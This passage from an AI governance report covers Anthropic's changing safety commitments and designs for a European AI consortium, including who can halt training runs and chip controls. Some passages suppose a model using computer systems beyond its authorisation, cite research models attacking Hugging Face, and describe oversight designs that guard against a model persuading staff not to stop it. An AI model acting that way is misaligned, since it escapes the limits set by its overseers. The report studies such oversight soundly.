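Outside reviewers at METR had been less certain. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the private figures implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the factor of two that the threshold required. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it in July.

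Anthropic therefore declared the threshold met when it could have argued for waiting, as GovAI's second reason predicts. But the declaration had milder consequences than it would have had under the old policy. It triggered outside review and more work on security and monitoring, but no automatic pause. A company about to sell shares also has a legal duty to tell investors about important risks. The declaration appeared in a securities filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

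Competition also limits what outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other companies go faster. If he is right, a developer in a race cannot fully prove that it is keeping its commitments without speeding up the race.

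### What Anthropic gave up anyway

Anthropic has continued to make costly choices that no rule required. Amodei listed several in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had criticised the company. Anthropic blocks so many biology questions that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. It also refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

Amodei's best example is Claude Mythos. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then it offered them only to selected partners, who used them to repair their own systems. He says this probably used up much of a lead of several months. It is the clearest case so far of a developer giving up lead time for safety, although the account is his own and Anthropic could keep using the models internally.

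The company made another such choice in November. It delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which came after his public call for the industry to slow down.

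The six-week delay is almost as long as the typical lead, so Anthropic could lose its position. But HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company's newly listed shares were up 8% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that shareholders will always punish a pause.

Anthropic considers at least one of its new safety goals complete as of 6 October, almost three months before the deadline. The goal was for the company's own testing to match or exceed the results of all the outsiders it pays to look for ways round the safeguards that prevent its models from helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for this testing. However, the company had chosen a goal it thought it could reach, and it judged the result itself.

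### Safe Superintelligence and the cost of having no product

Sutskever tried to avoid commercial pressure altogether. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that customers and release dates would not influence its research.

Investors gave Safe Superintelligence $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion more the following spring, when they valued it at $32 billion. But rivals could still compete for its staff. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and, after failing, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Ilya Sutskever replaced him as chief executive.

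In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever argued that $3 billion goes further than it seems. He said the largest companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, so the gap in research is smaller than the gap in spending. A consortium without customers could make the same argument.

He also said that the plan to release nothing before superintelligence might change, because development might take longer than expected and people might need to see powerful AI in use before they could understand or prepare for it. This is a good argument for releasing models, and it would also suit a company that needed income. By then Safe Superintelligence had not released a model, and it made none of the models that led the Epoch AI or Artificial Analysis indexes in 2026.

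Safe Superintelligence's isolation makes it hard to judge. The company may have made progress that it has not published, but outsiders have no product to test and no detailed safety policy to compare with its conduct. By staying secretive, it gives up most of the influence that Anthropic gains from publishing its methods and policies. It still depends on investors, who will eventually want either a product or good evidence that one is coming.

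### Whether commitments bend or improve

The companies' records support two readings, that competition weakened their safety commitments or that they were simply correcting mistakes. In support of the first, OpenAI and Anthropic dropped or weakened the promises that could have forced them to lose a race: to help a rival, cap profits, reserve computing power for safety, and pause regardless of what others did. They kept or added measures that rarely force a delay, such as reports, tests and public goals. If they had only been correcting mistakes, some of the most demanding promises would probably have become stricter.

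On the second reading, the early promises were poorly designed, and the companies now take more care than when they made them. Anthropic wrote its first policy before anyone knew how to test for many of the dangers it covered. It has since opened itself to outside reviewers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused training in 2026 without a clear obligation to do so. OpenAI's promise about a future race was much stronger in 2018 than it is now, but the company then had nothing like its present system for monitoring its models.

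The two readings are compatible, because safety practice has improved in many respects while the companies' obligations have weakened. The companies still make sacrifices, but they now choose when, so outsiders depend more on the judgement of whoever is in charge. Relying on that judgement may be enough while Amodei is willing to delay a model by six weeks, but it offers less protection if a successor is unwilling or a rival is about to take a permanent lead.

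In 2024 Guerreschi similarly criticized the leading companies' promises to share control of AGI with humanity. He thought they would sound increasingly empty unless the companies set precise dates and procedures for handing over power.

### What carries over to a consortium lab

A consortium lab would face no pressure from shareholders hoping for a hundredfold return, but it would face pressure from its member governments. They would have to justify the cost to voters, and several already describe European AI projects as a way to catch up with the United States and China. A minister who has promised technological independence may dislike a six-month safety delay as much as an investor would.

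Governments can make a safety rule harder to undo by putting it in the treaty or statute that creates the laboratory, so that managers cannot change it by themselves. But a rule that is hard to change can become outdated. If a treaty had fixed Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would still have to tighten its safeguards automatically for a kind of autonomy that it no longer considers dangerous enough to justify them. Member governments could instead put the principle in the treaty and let technical experts revise the tests.

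The Superalignment pledge suggests that a consortium should promise its safety teams a share of the computing power it has each year, and publish how much they actually receive. This would be simple for EFAI, because its member states plan to contribute computing time in hours. A fifth of its allotment would be 20 million processor-hours a year, and anyone could compare that figure with the hours the safety teams used.

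Copying Anthropic's lead condition would achieve very little, because a consortium that starts behind would have no significant lead to trigger it. But a lagging laboratory is better placed to make an unconditional pledge to pause. Anthropic fears that if it paused, careless developers would set the pace. A laboratory a year behind does not set the pace, so pausing would not give anyone else the lead, although the laboratory would fall further behind.

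The pledge would become harder to keep as the consortium caught up, since the consortium would give up more with each delay. The members would be wise to make the pledge before they had anything to lose, and to decide in advance who could release them from it. They would also need the staff to accept it. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not keep the researchers without him, and a consortium's researchers could leave for a company just as easily.

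## Who decides inside a consortium

A pledge to pause is effective only if someone has the authority to stop the work. At a company, that is usually the chief executive. In a consortium, managers, outside experts and member governments would share the authority, and they would have different reasons to hurry or to wait. The Centre for Future Generations has published the most detailed plan for dividing that authority. The Global Public Benefit AI Lab offers a looser one, and a third proposal, for an AGI project run by the US government, gives the most detail on how to stop a training run.

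### Programme directors and member states

The Centre for Future Generations based its 2025 blueprint for a CERN for AI on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. ARPA hires talented programme directors, gives each an ambitious problem and a fixed term, and lets them decide whom to fund. Under the blueprint, a candidate would spend three months refining a plan with a panel of independent experts before the institution's leaders approved or rejected it. An approved programme would run for five to seven years, with outside reviews at agreed points.

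Most programmes would work through universities and companies across Europe. Full-time teams inside the institution would train large models and do sensitive research, such as cybersecurity work that could also help attackers. The leaders would assign each programme to a lower or upper security tier, and upper-tier programmes would almost always use in-house teams.

The blueprint would reserve at least 25% of computing and staff spending for foundational research, to protect it from projects with quicker returns. This minimum protects safety less than it seems to, because the blueprint counts work on more reliable reasoning as foundational. Managers could meet the minimum with work that mainly makes models more capable.

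Each state would have one political representative on a Member Representative Board. Votes could depend partly on how much each state had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The Centre prefers politicians to scientists on the board because it expects governments to seek influence anyway and would rather they did so openly. The board would set strategy and receive quarterly reports but stay out of daily operations. The Centre takes this arrangement from the European Space Agency.

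Two boards of independent experts would advise them. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institution was keeping to its purpose and publish part of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on larger systems and model releases, and audit compliance with the institution's safety rules. The table shows how the blueprint divides the decisions that most affect speed and safety.

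| Decision | Who proposes or advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing research | Expert panels, Mission Alignment Board | The leadership team |
| Releasing a major model | Scaling and Deployment Board | Member Representative Board |
| Halting a training run | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sharing other results | Programme directors | The leadership team |
| Admitting a member | An existing member that sponsors the applicant | The members, by vote |
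| Replacing the Executive Director | Not specified | Member Representative Board |

The Executive Director could overrule or dismiss any member of the leadership team. One member, the Director of Security, would police safety day to day and share responsibility for enforcing the safety rules with the Scaling and Deployment Board. The Director of Security could therefore lose the job for delaying a model that the Executive Director wanted to finish. The expert board would be outside the Executive Director's control, but it could only advise and audit.

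### Releases and membership

Under the blueprint, the institution would share its most advanced models in three stages, depending on how dangerous the models are. It would begin by publishing them openly. Once models became too risky for that, it would license their weights (the trained parameters) to vetted companies in return for programme funding. If they became more dangerous still, it would keep the weights and sell access through its own product team.

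This is sensible, but the institution would have more to gain from releasing a model just when release became most dangerous. The Centre expects that income from direct access could exceed what the programmes need and thinks member states might share the surplus. The states that vote on release would then have a financial interest in the result.

Membership would also be tiered. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to upper-tier work, while partial members would be limited to less sensitive research and products. The Centre wants Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, partly to show that countries outside the EU can join. Changing the rules on expansion could require a supermajority of both the founders and all full members, so later members could not easily redirect the institution.

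A member that broke the rules could lose its vote, then its access to sensitive technology, and finally its membership. Grounds for expulsion would include sharing technology without permission and "deliberate obstruction" of the mission. Unless obstruction is clearly defined, a majority in a hurry could use that ground against a state that kept voting to delay a model.

For the legal form, the Centre recommends a Joint Undertaking, a public-private research body that EU law already provides for. It can accept money from governments and companies, include countries outside the EU, and pay competitive salaries. EuroHPC, an existing Joint Undertaking, began work only ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it adopted restrictive hiring rules that the law did not require. In their report on 2023, the EU's auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff and had missed its recruitment target.

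CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the opposing view of two AI researchers, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who want an institution founded by treaty, as CERN was, for the independence and stability a treaty gives. The Centre answers that negotiating a treaty would take too long. The choice also affects how durable a safety rule would be. EU governments create a Joint Undertaking through a regulation, which they can later amend by qualified majority, whereas changing a treaty usually requires every member to agree. A consortium could start as a Joint Undertaking and negotiate a treaty before it reached the frontier.

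### Investors and early members of the Global Public Benefit AI Lab

The Global Public Benefit AI Lab's non-voting shares would keep investors out of its decisions, but a company could still take part in them by becoming one of the first seven partners, who would have temporary decision-making rights. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative did not specify what those partners would decide or for how long. Under the Centre's stricter blueprint, companies could only advise.

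Privileges for early members help to recruit states, because no state wants to be the first to pay. But they would apply in the Lab's first years, when its members would be writing its safety rules and it would need money most. Later members could correct bad rules if the privileges expired on a fixed date, but if ending them required the privileged members' consent, they might last much longer than the prospectus implies.

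Partner companies' permanent access to the Lab's technology can also make a halt less effective. If the Lab stopped a training run, a partner that already knew the Lab's methods could start a similar one in its own data centre, unless the Lab's safety limits covered that work too.

### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took control of AGI development. She doesn't argue for or against this, and she leaves the danger of concentrating power in one project mostly to others. Her summary announces four priorities, but the report sets out only three: to keep measuring how hard alignment is, to remain able to abandon rapid development, and to plan from the start for what follows AGI. She then proposes seven safety features:

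- **Reporting.** Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. They can also dissent anonymously through a representative.
- **Pauses.** Both junior staff and national leaders can halt a training run.
- **A board with binding authority.** Technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, approve larger training runs and the internal use of new models.
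- **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the probability of catastrophe.
- **An intelligence and crisis office.** It tracks foreign projects and prepares for emergencies such as stolen weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- **A verification project.** It develops ways to check that countries are keeping to an international agreement.
- **A plan for automated research.** It limits the authority of AI systems and how much they may speed up the work.

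Under the pause procedure, any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a run through a single designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it. The person who called the halt might have to give the audit and risk teams a written justification within the hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.

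Toyota production workers can similarly pull a cord to stop the line if they suspect a fault. For urgent reports, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system for sending warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Before a run could resume, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing was safe. The team would need a similar case before and after the first stage of training, before internal use, and before the model received access to more systems. The board would need a supermajority to let the project proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

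Her main model for the board is the body that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. The energy department can reject that body's recommendations, but she wants the AI board's decisions to be binding. Finding members would be difficult, because few people both understand frontier AI well and have no ties to the companies that build it.

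### Stopping a run with a rival weeks from release

Suppose evaluators test the consortium's model partway through training and find that it has used computer systems it was not authorised to use. The model needs two more weeks of training, and a rival expects to release a comparable one in three weeks, so a long halt would let the rival release first.

Under the Centre's blueprint, the evaluators would probably take the finding to the Director of Security. The Executive Director could stop the run that day or order it to continue. The Scaling and Deployment Board might object and alert the member states. The member states' surest remedy would be to replace the Executive Director, but seven or more governments are unlikely to agree on that in three weeks. If nobody alerted them, they might not learn of the problem until the next quarterly report.

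The states would have more power at the end of training, because they would have to approve a major release. But a model can do harm before it is released, as OpenAI's research models did when they attacked Hugging Face.

The Global Public Benefit AI Lab has no published procedure for a halt. Its member states would presumably decide, and its sister agency for AI safety might also intervene, although the same states would govern both. Partner companies would be waiting for a product that customers had bought in advance.

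In the centralised project, an evaluator could stop the training run within minutes, and the board would probably receive the case by the end of the day. The president could also order a halt, but would have no formal power to restart training over the board's objection. The president could still pressure the board or ask Congress to change the law.

| Design | Who could stop the run | How quickly | Who could overrule them |
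|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | The Executive Director, by implication | The same day | Member states, probably by replacing the director |
| Global Public Benefit AI Lab | Member states, by implication | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Any technical employee, or the president | Minutes | The board |

A consortium could adopt the employee's right to halt training runs more easily than the rest of Hastings-Woodhouse's design. Staff might stop runs by mistake or to sabotage them, so she would require senior approval for any halt longer than about an hour. Even if each of 300 employees called one unnecessary three-hour halt every ten years, the project would lose only 90 hours a year, or about 1% of its training time.

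The harder decision is whether to extend the halt, and what the states are asked to vote on could matter more than how many of them are worried. Suppose that seven states have 30%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the votes, and that a decision needs two-thirds. The largest contributor and any one ally have at least 35%, so they can keep the run going if the vote is on stopping it, or keep it stopped if the vote is on restarting it. A consortium that wanted caution should therefore make stopping the default and require a two-thirds vote to resume.

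That rule would create a different danger, because a state might prolong a halt to help one of its own companies. The Centre has a similar worry about states steering research money towards their national industries. An independent safety panel would have less reason than ministers to favour a national company, but it would need protection from both governments and managers.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists rules for an outside supervisor with the power to stop a laboratory. The supervisor could order a short emergency stop, which only an independent body could extend. The laboratory would have the right to a fast appeal. Anyone who overrode the supervisor would have to do so under their own name and publish the reason. The supervisor's decisions not to act would also go on record, since regulators can fail by never using their powers. Supervisors would serve fixed terms and wait before taking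 a job at the laboratory.

The same paper warns that a contract is weakest when it is most important for a laboratory to stop its work. A laboratory that could lose years of work might withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. Member states could reduce this risk by putting the supervisor's powers into law wherever the consortium had computers. They could also refuse computing time to any partner that resumed a halted run elsewhere, though that would not stop a company with its own chips.

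It also matters who judges how close the rival is. In the scenario, managers have an incentive to believe the rival will release its model in three weeks, because that strengthens their case for continuing. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the office that tracks competitors separate from the teams that build AI. She cites Manhattan Project scientists who later thought inaccurate reports of German and Soviet progress had caused much of the project's haste. A consortium's safety panel should be able to see reports on rivals and question the people who wrote them.

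### CERN and the value of patience

CERN shows that European states can govern an expensive laboratory together for decades. By Seifert's account, almost four and a half years passed between a speech in December 1949 and the ratification of CERN's convention by all twelve founding states. At the pace of 2024–2026, the top-scoring AI model would have changed about 30 times in that period.

Each member state has one vote in CERN's council, although richer states pay more. New members commit to at least seven years of funding, which lets the laboratory plan machines that take longer to build than most governments stay in office. CERN's best-known results include the World Wide Web, which its scientists developed from 1989 to share information, and the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

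This patience works in physics because a discovery keeps its scientific value when the laboratory publishes it. If a new accelerator starts a year late, physicists have to wait, but no careless competitor gains power over anyone in the meantime. An AI consortium that took as long to agree on its rules could have an obsolete research programme before it hired anyone.

CERN could also be open because its founders kept the most dangerous work out of it. Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who did much to establish it, had turned down a professorship in Chicago because of the secrecy of research there. According to Seifert, American officials liked the idea of a laboratory without test reactors because it would occupy European physicists without spreading nuclear weapons. This motive is uncertain, since Seifert describes his account as a patchwork of inferences based on about 20 hours of research.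 A consortium that trained frontier models would have the dangerous technology inside its laboratory.

### ITER and contributions in kind

ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a closer match in cost and complexity. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Europe contributes 45.6% of construction costs, while China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States contribute 9.1% each. Most of this comes as components, systems and buildings instead of cash. This lets each member spend its money at home and gain experience in fusion technology, but ITER's managers have to assemble a reactor from parts they did not buy, made by suppliers they cannot easily replace.

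Construction of ITER began in 2010, and the machine was due to produce its first plasma (the hot, charged gas in which fusion happens) in 2018. In 2016 the council postponed this to 2025. In June 2024 the managers proposed another plan, which drops the early test and begins research with a more complete machine in 2034, as Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* reports. The plan delays operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for full fusion power, from 2035 to 2039 and adds €5 billion to the cost. IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline* notes that in-kind contributions make precise cost estimates difficult.

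Contributions in kind were only one cause of ITER's delay. ITER is the first machine of its type, and the 2024 plan also allows more time for testing and changes the material of the reactor's inner wall. ITER (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget for 2024 and 2025, and ITER (2026) again described good progress in June. Both reports measure progress against the 2024 plan, so they show that the managers can now meet a realistic schedule, but not that they have recovered the lost years.

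ITER's approvals are also slow. The council let managers use the new plan as a working schedule before approving it. Barabaschi (2025), ITER's director-general, wrote that the council had signalled its overall approval, although national governments still had to approve spending until the end of 2028. This pace may be reasonable for a machine with decades of work ahead of it, but an AI consortium that needed a year to approve a change of plan would miss several generations of models.

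Much of EFAI's support would also come in kind, as processor-hours and engineers' time. Computing time is easier to combine than reactor parts, but the laboratory would depend on each state to deliver suitable machines when it needed them for a large run. Member states could avoid ITER's worst problem by paying cash into a common fund and letting the laboratory buy what it needed, though their own companies might get less work.

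### SEMATECH and shared research

Of the three precedents, only SEMATECH began as a response to commercial competition. Fourteen American chipmakers founded it with government help in 1987, when they were losing market share to Japan. Reason's *Dram Scam* (1992) reports that SEMATECH's members made 80% of American semiconductor sales and paid half its annual budget of about $240 million. The defence department paid $100 million, and state and local governments supplied most of the rest. Reason, a libertarian magazine, was criticising the subsidy but had no obvious motive to distort these figures.

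Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, used company accounts to test two explanations of what SEMATECH did. Members should have spent more on research if SEMATECH committed them to work that also benefited their competitors, and less if it let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone. Irwin and Klenow found that members spent around $300 million a year less, and concluded that they were mainly sharing work.

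*SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review, describes the measured effect as small and only marginally statistically significant. Lower spending also does not mean the companies learned less, since they could have obtained the same results for less money. But it does weaken the argument for the subsidy, because the companies would probably have paid for much of the research themselves.

American chipmakers regained some of their market share, and supporters gave SEMATECH part of the credit. But in Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, Irwin and Klenow attribute the "slight rebound" more to a weaker dollar, U.S.-Japan trade deals, and a market shift away from memory chips, a Japanese strength. All of this happened in the same few years, so nobody can separate SEMATECH's contribution with much confidence.

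The result is more encouraging for joint AI safety research than for joint frontier models. SEMATECH's members shared manufacturing research but still designed and sold their own chips, so they never had to agree on when to release a product. AI companies could share tests, monitoring tools and ways to contain agents in the same way. The case for subsidising this work is stronger if companies would otherwise neglect it, but SEMATECH's record suggests that governments should check whether subsidies add to companies' own safety spending or merely replace it.

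SEMATECH also had most of the US chip industry united against foreign competitors. The Lab has announced no partners among the leading AI companies, and EFAI's founders have no company at the frontier. A consortium without the leading companies can still share costs, but its members would lack the knowledge that only those companies have.

### More members and more places to steal from

A consortium would also have to decide who could see its models. Each additional member brings money and expertise, but also staff, contractors and networks that a spy could target. Suppose that every site with a copy of a model has an independent 5% chance each year of losing it to a thief. With n sites, the chance of at least one theft is

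1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each site has a 5% chance of having the model stolen, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 30% for seven sites (the number of EFAI's founding states) and 72% for 25. The 5% is invented, and real risks would not be independent, because thieves can use the same software flaw at several sites. But one theft would be enough to lose control of the model permanently.

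Not every member needs a copy of the model's weights. The Centre would keep sensitive work at a central site and spread less sensitive programmes across Europe, which would also give more countries a share of the spending. Outside experts could test a model through a controlled connection without being able to download it. The second stage of the Centre's release plan is riskier because every company that licensed the weights would hold a copy, and the weights could be stolen from a licensee with weak security even if the central site were well guarded.

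Member governments could also improve security by sharing intelligence, vetting staff and protecting buildings. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that developers may be unable to stop theft by well-resourced states without government help. She also proposes disconnecting the training computers from outside networks. That would rule out a remote off switch, so even a president's order to halt would have to go through the designated colleague on site.

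Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the consortium is keeping its promises. The Centre wants openness to be the default and would treat hiding information without a clear security reason as grounds for ending a programme. The Lab would publish nearly all of its critical software, with proof that its servers were running the published version, but would withhold dangerous weights. Experts chosen by the member states would inspect the weights in private, much as parliamentary committees oversee intelligence agencies. This is a reasonable compromise, although each inspector would be another person a spy could approach.

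A manager could also use security as an excuse to hide a failed test or an ignored warning. *Who Can Say No?* would require laboratories to record and publish every limit on a supervisor's access, so that exceptions could not multiply unnoticed. A consortium could follow this rule by publishing the date of each halt, who ended it and why, while leaving out technical details about its models that would help a thief or a rival.

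Open science conflicts most directly with protecting model weights. Universities can check and extend research more easily if they can download the model, but nobody can recall a model after it has been downloaded. The Centre for Future Generations proposes deciding case by case whether to release weights as capabilities grow. EFAI has promised open science but has not yet set rules for its models' weights. Its members should agree on those rules before the laboratory recruits academics with that promise, because researchers who joined to publish may leave if it later withholds their best work.

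## Restraining or joining with competitors

Even a well-governed consortium would have rivals that ignored its rules. To stay ahead of them in open competition, it would have to keep releasing better models while spending more on safety. This would be easier if the rivals slowed down, joined the consortium or lost access to the chips they need. Proposals to bring this about range from promises between companies to a ban on every frontier project except one. The stronger proposals would protect a consortium better, but more governments would have to agree to them.

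### Voluntary pacing

Pacing means slowing frontier development to give safety work time to catch up. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them and would coordinate on the pace of progress, while governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

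A company is more willing to slow down if it can confirm that its rivals have done the same. Embedded evaluators do not slow anyone down by themselves, but they can provide this confirmation, only if they are free to publish what they find. However, Anthropic has already removed much of the evidence from one of METR's assessments for commercial reasons.

The most formal voluntary arrangement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists four commitments: internal controls that track what models can do, company teams to run them, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

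On 3 December, officials met representatives of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its team and hire an auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. Most of the accord has therefore not yet taken effect.

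No law enforces these promises, but *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that they could shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. For example, a court might ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its competitors did.

None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a voluntary limit would be fragile. If each of the six signatories had an independent 90% chance of keeping to such a limit for a year, the chance that all six would do so would be 53%. The real figure could be lower, because if one company defected, the others would have a reason to follow. Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are only months behind, have not signed.

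Companies that agreed to slow down together might also break competition law. European Union law prohibits companies from agreeing to restrict technical development, although it exempts some agreements that bring wider benefits. American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself. A company can avoid this problem by making its promise alone, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators. Governments can also impose a limit or protect an agreement by law. The US Defense Production Act, for instance, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they take part in certain government-sponsored agreements.

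A lagging consortium would gain from pacing if it did not slow down itself. Suppose it started 16 months behind, as Mistral was in April 2026, or about 19 points on Epoch AI's index. If the leaders halved their pace to 7 points a year and the consortium improved by 14, it would catch up in less than three years. But the leaders would see the gap closing and could cite that as their reason to speed up again. A consortium that wanted pacing to last would have to accept the same limit, and then it would stay behind.

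### Merging the leading developers

Brundage proposes combining rivals so that they would no longer have to trust each other to slow down. In his version of a CERN for AI, a small but growing group of companies and countries would pool their frontier work in a civilian project that would eventually become the leading developer.

The order of the work is central to the plan. The members would first design secure chips and data centres together. They would then share safety research, test each other's models for weaknesses and agree on conditions for building stronger systems. They would pool computing power, engineers and secret methods to build AI well beyond human intelligence only after these steps. Finally, they would distribute the benefits, mostly through remote access and weaker versions of the models. Brundage puts security first because thieves would probably take whatever the project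 built, and some of them would be reckless.

He argues that a project far ahead of everyone else could take its time on safety, and that a small rival could not overtake it even by ignoring safety completely. The race model gives a similar result because a merger widens the gap to the nearest remaining team.

The formula used earlier to convert budgets into time gives a rough idea of how much wider. If four companies with equal budgets put everything into one project, it would have four times the budget of each:

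ln(4) ÷ ln(3.5 × 3.2) ≈ 0.57 years, or about seven months.

A merger of the four leading American companies would therefore roughly double the average seven-month gap between American and Chinese models. The gain could be larger, because each company seems to have useful methods the others lack. Brundage notes that one company's published advances often surprise the others. The gain could be smaller if the companies spent a year arguing over whose methods to use. The merged project would gain those months only once, so to stay ahead it would still have to increase its spending as fast as its rivals.

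Everyone in the project would also know more secrets worth stealing. Brundage suggests testing whether the project could divide knowledge of its methods among its members so that no one person could take them all to a rival. He recognises that this might make the project harder for outsiders to trust.

Boards, shareholders, governments and competition authorities would all have to approve a merger. Brundage thinks that companies might join to avoid stricter regulation or nationalisation, and that countries might join for access to the technology and a say in its use. These reasons were probably more persuasive when the companies were smaller. Anthropic now has public shareholders and annualised revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, so a merger would have to offer its shareholders a great deal.

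Some of the people who would have to agree say they want to go more slowly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken in favour of a CERN-style project for AGI. Finke reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a slower pace when they spoke at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Neither has proposed merging his company with the other's.

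### An allied partnership backed by control of chips

A merger does not restrain developers that stay outside it. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes limiting those developers as well, through four institutions that governments could build up gradually.

National regulators would first require developers to report any training run above about 10²⁶ operations. Later they would ask for a risk assessment before the run, and eventually the run might also need their approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor these national rules and help share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar states from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. The United States and its allies would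 then run frontier training in a joint project with companies. The project would begin as a pilot, later absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

The system depends on access to chips. Every advanced chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said. Auditors could also send a chip a cryptographic puzzle without warning. A chip that failed to solve it in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about the work.

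Belfield argues for chip control mainly on physical grounds. He estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-class processors and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Such a run would be hard to hide. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one, in which each controlled item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less effective if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power or across many scattered sites.

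The United States would have to agree first, because American companies design most AI chips. The countries that make the chips and the machines that print them would have to agree next. China would not have to agree at the start, but the plan depends on China wanting foreign chips enough to accept inspection, which is becoming less certain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, on the "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China is allowed to buy. Chinese companies are developing their own chips, though he thinks they are probably many years behind.

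Current American controls also lack the central offer in Belfield's plan, since China cannot earn an exemption by regulating its developers well. On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The opening lines of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a US-led statement on AI supply chains, commit the signatories to prosperity, technological progress and economic security rather than safety. Governments have created some of the tools a chips agreement would need, but they are using them to compete.

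Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. A consortium that relied on them would have to survive open competition in the meantime.

### One permitted project

The strongest proposals would prohibit competition at the frontier. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) describe a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only organisation allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which they put at about the size of ChatGPT. Below that limit, developers of potentially dangerous systems would have to show regulators that their work was safe, and everyone else could continue as before.

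MAGIC would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. It would maintain a "kill switch", with systems to detect danger, alert officials and halt training or withdraw a model. Regulators would hold regular drills to measure how long a halt took. Because nobody could lawfully overtake it, MAGIC could delay for as long as its safety research required.

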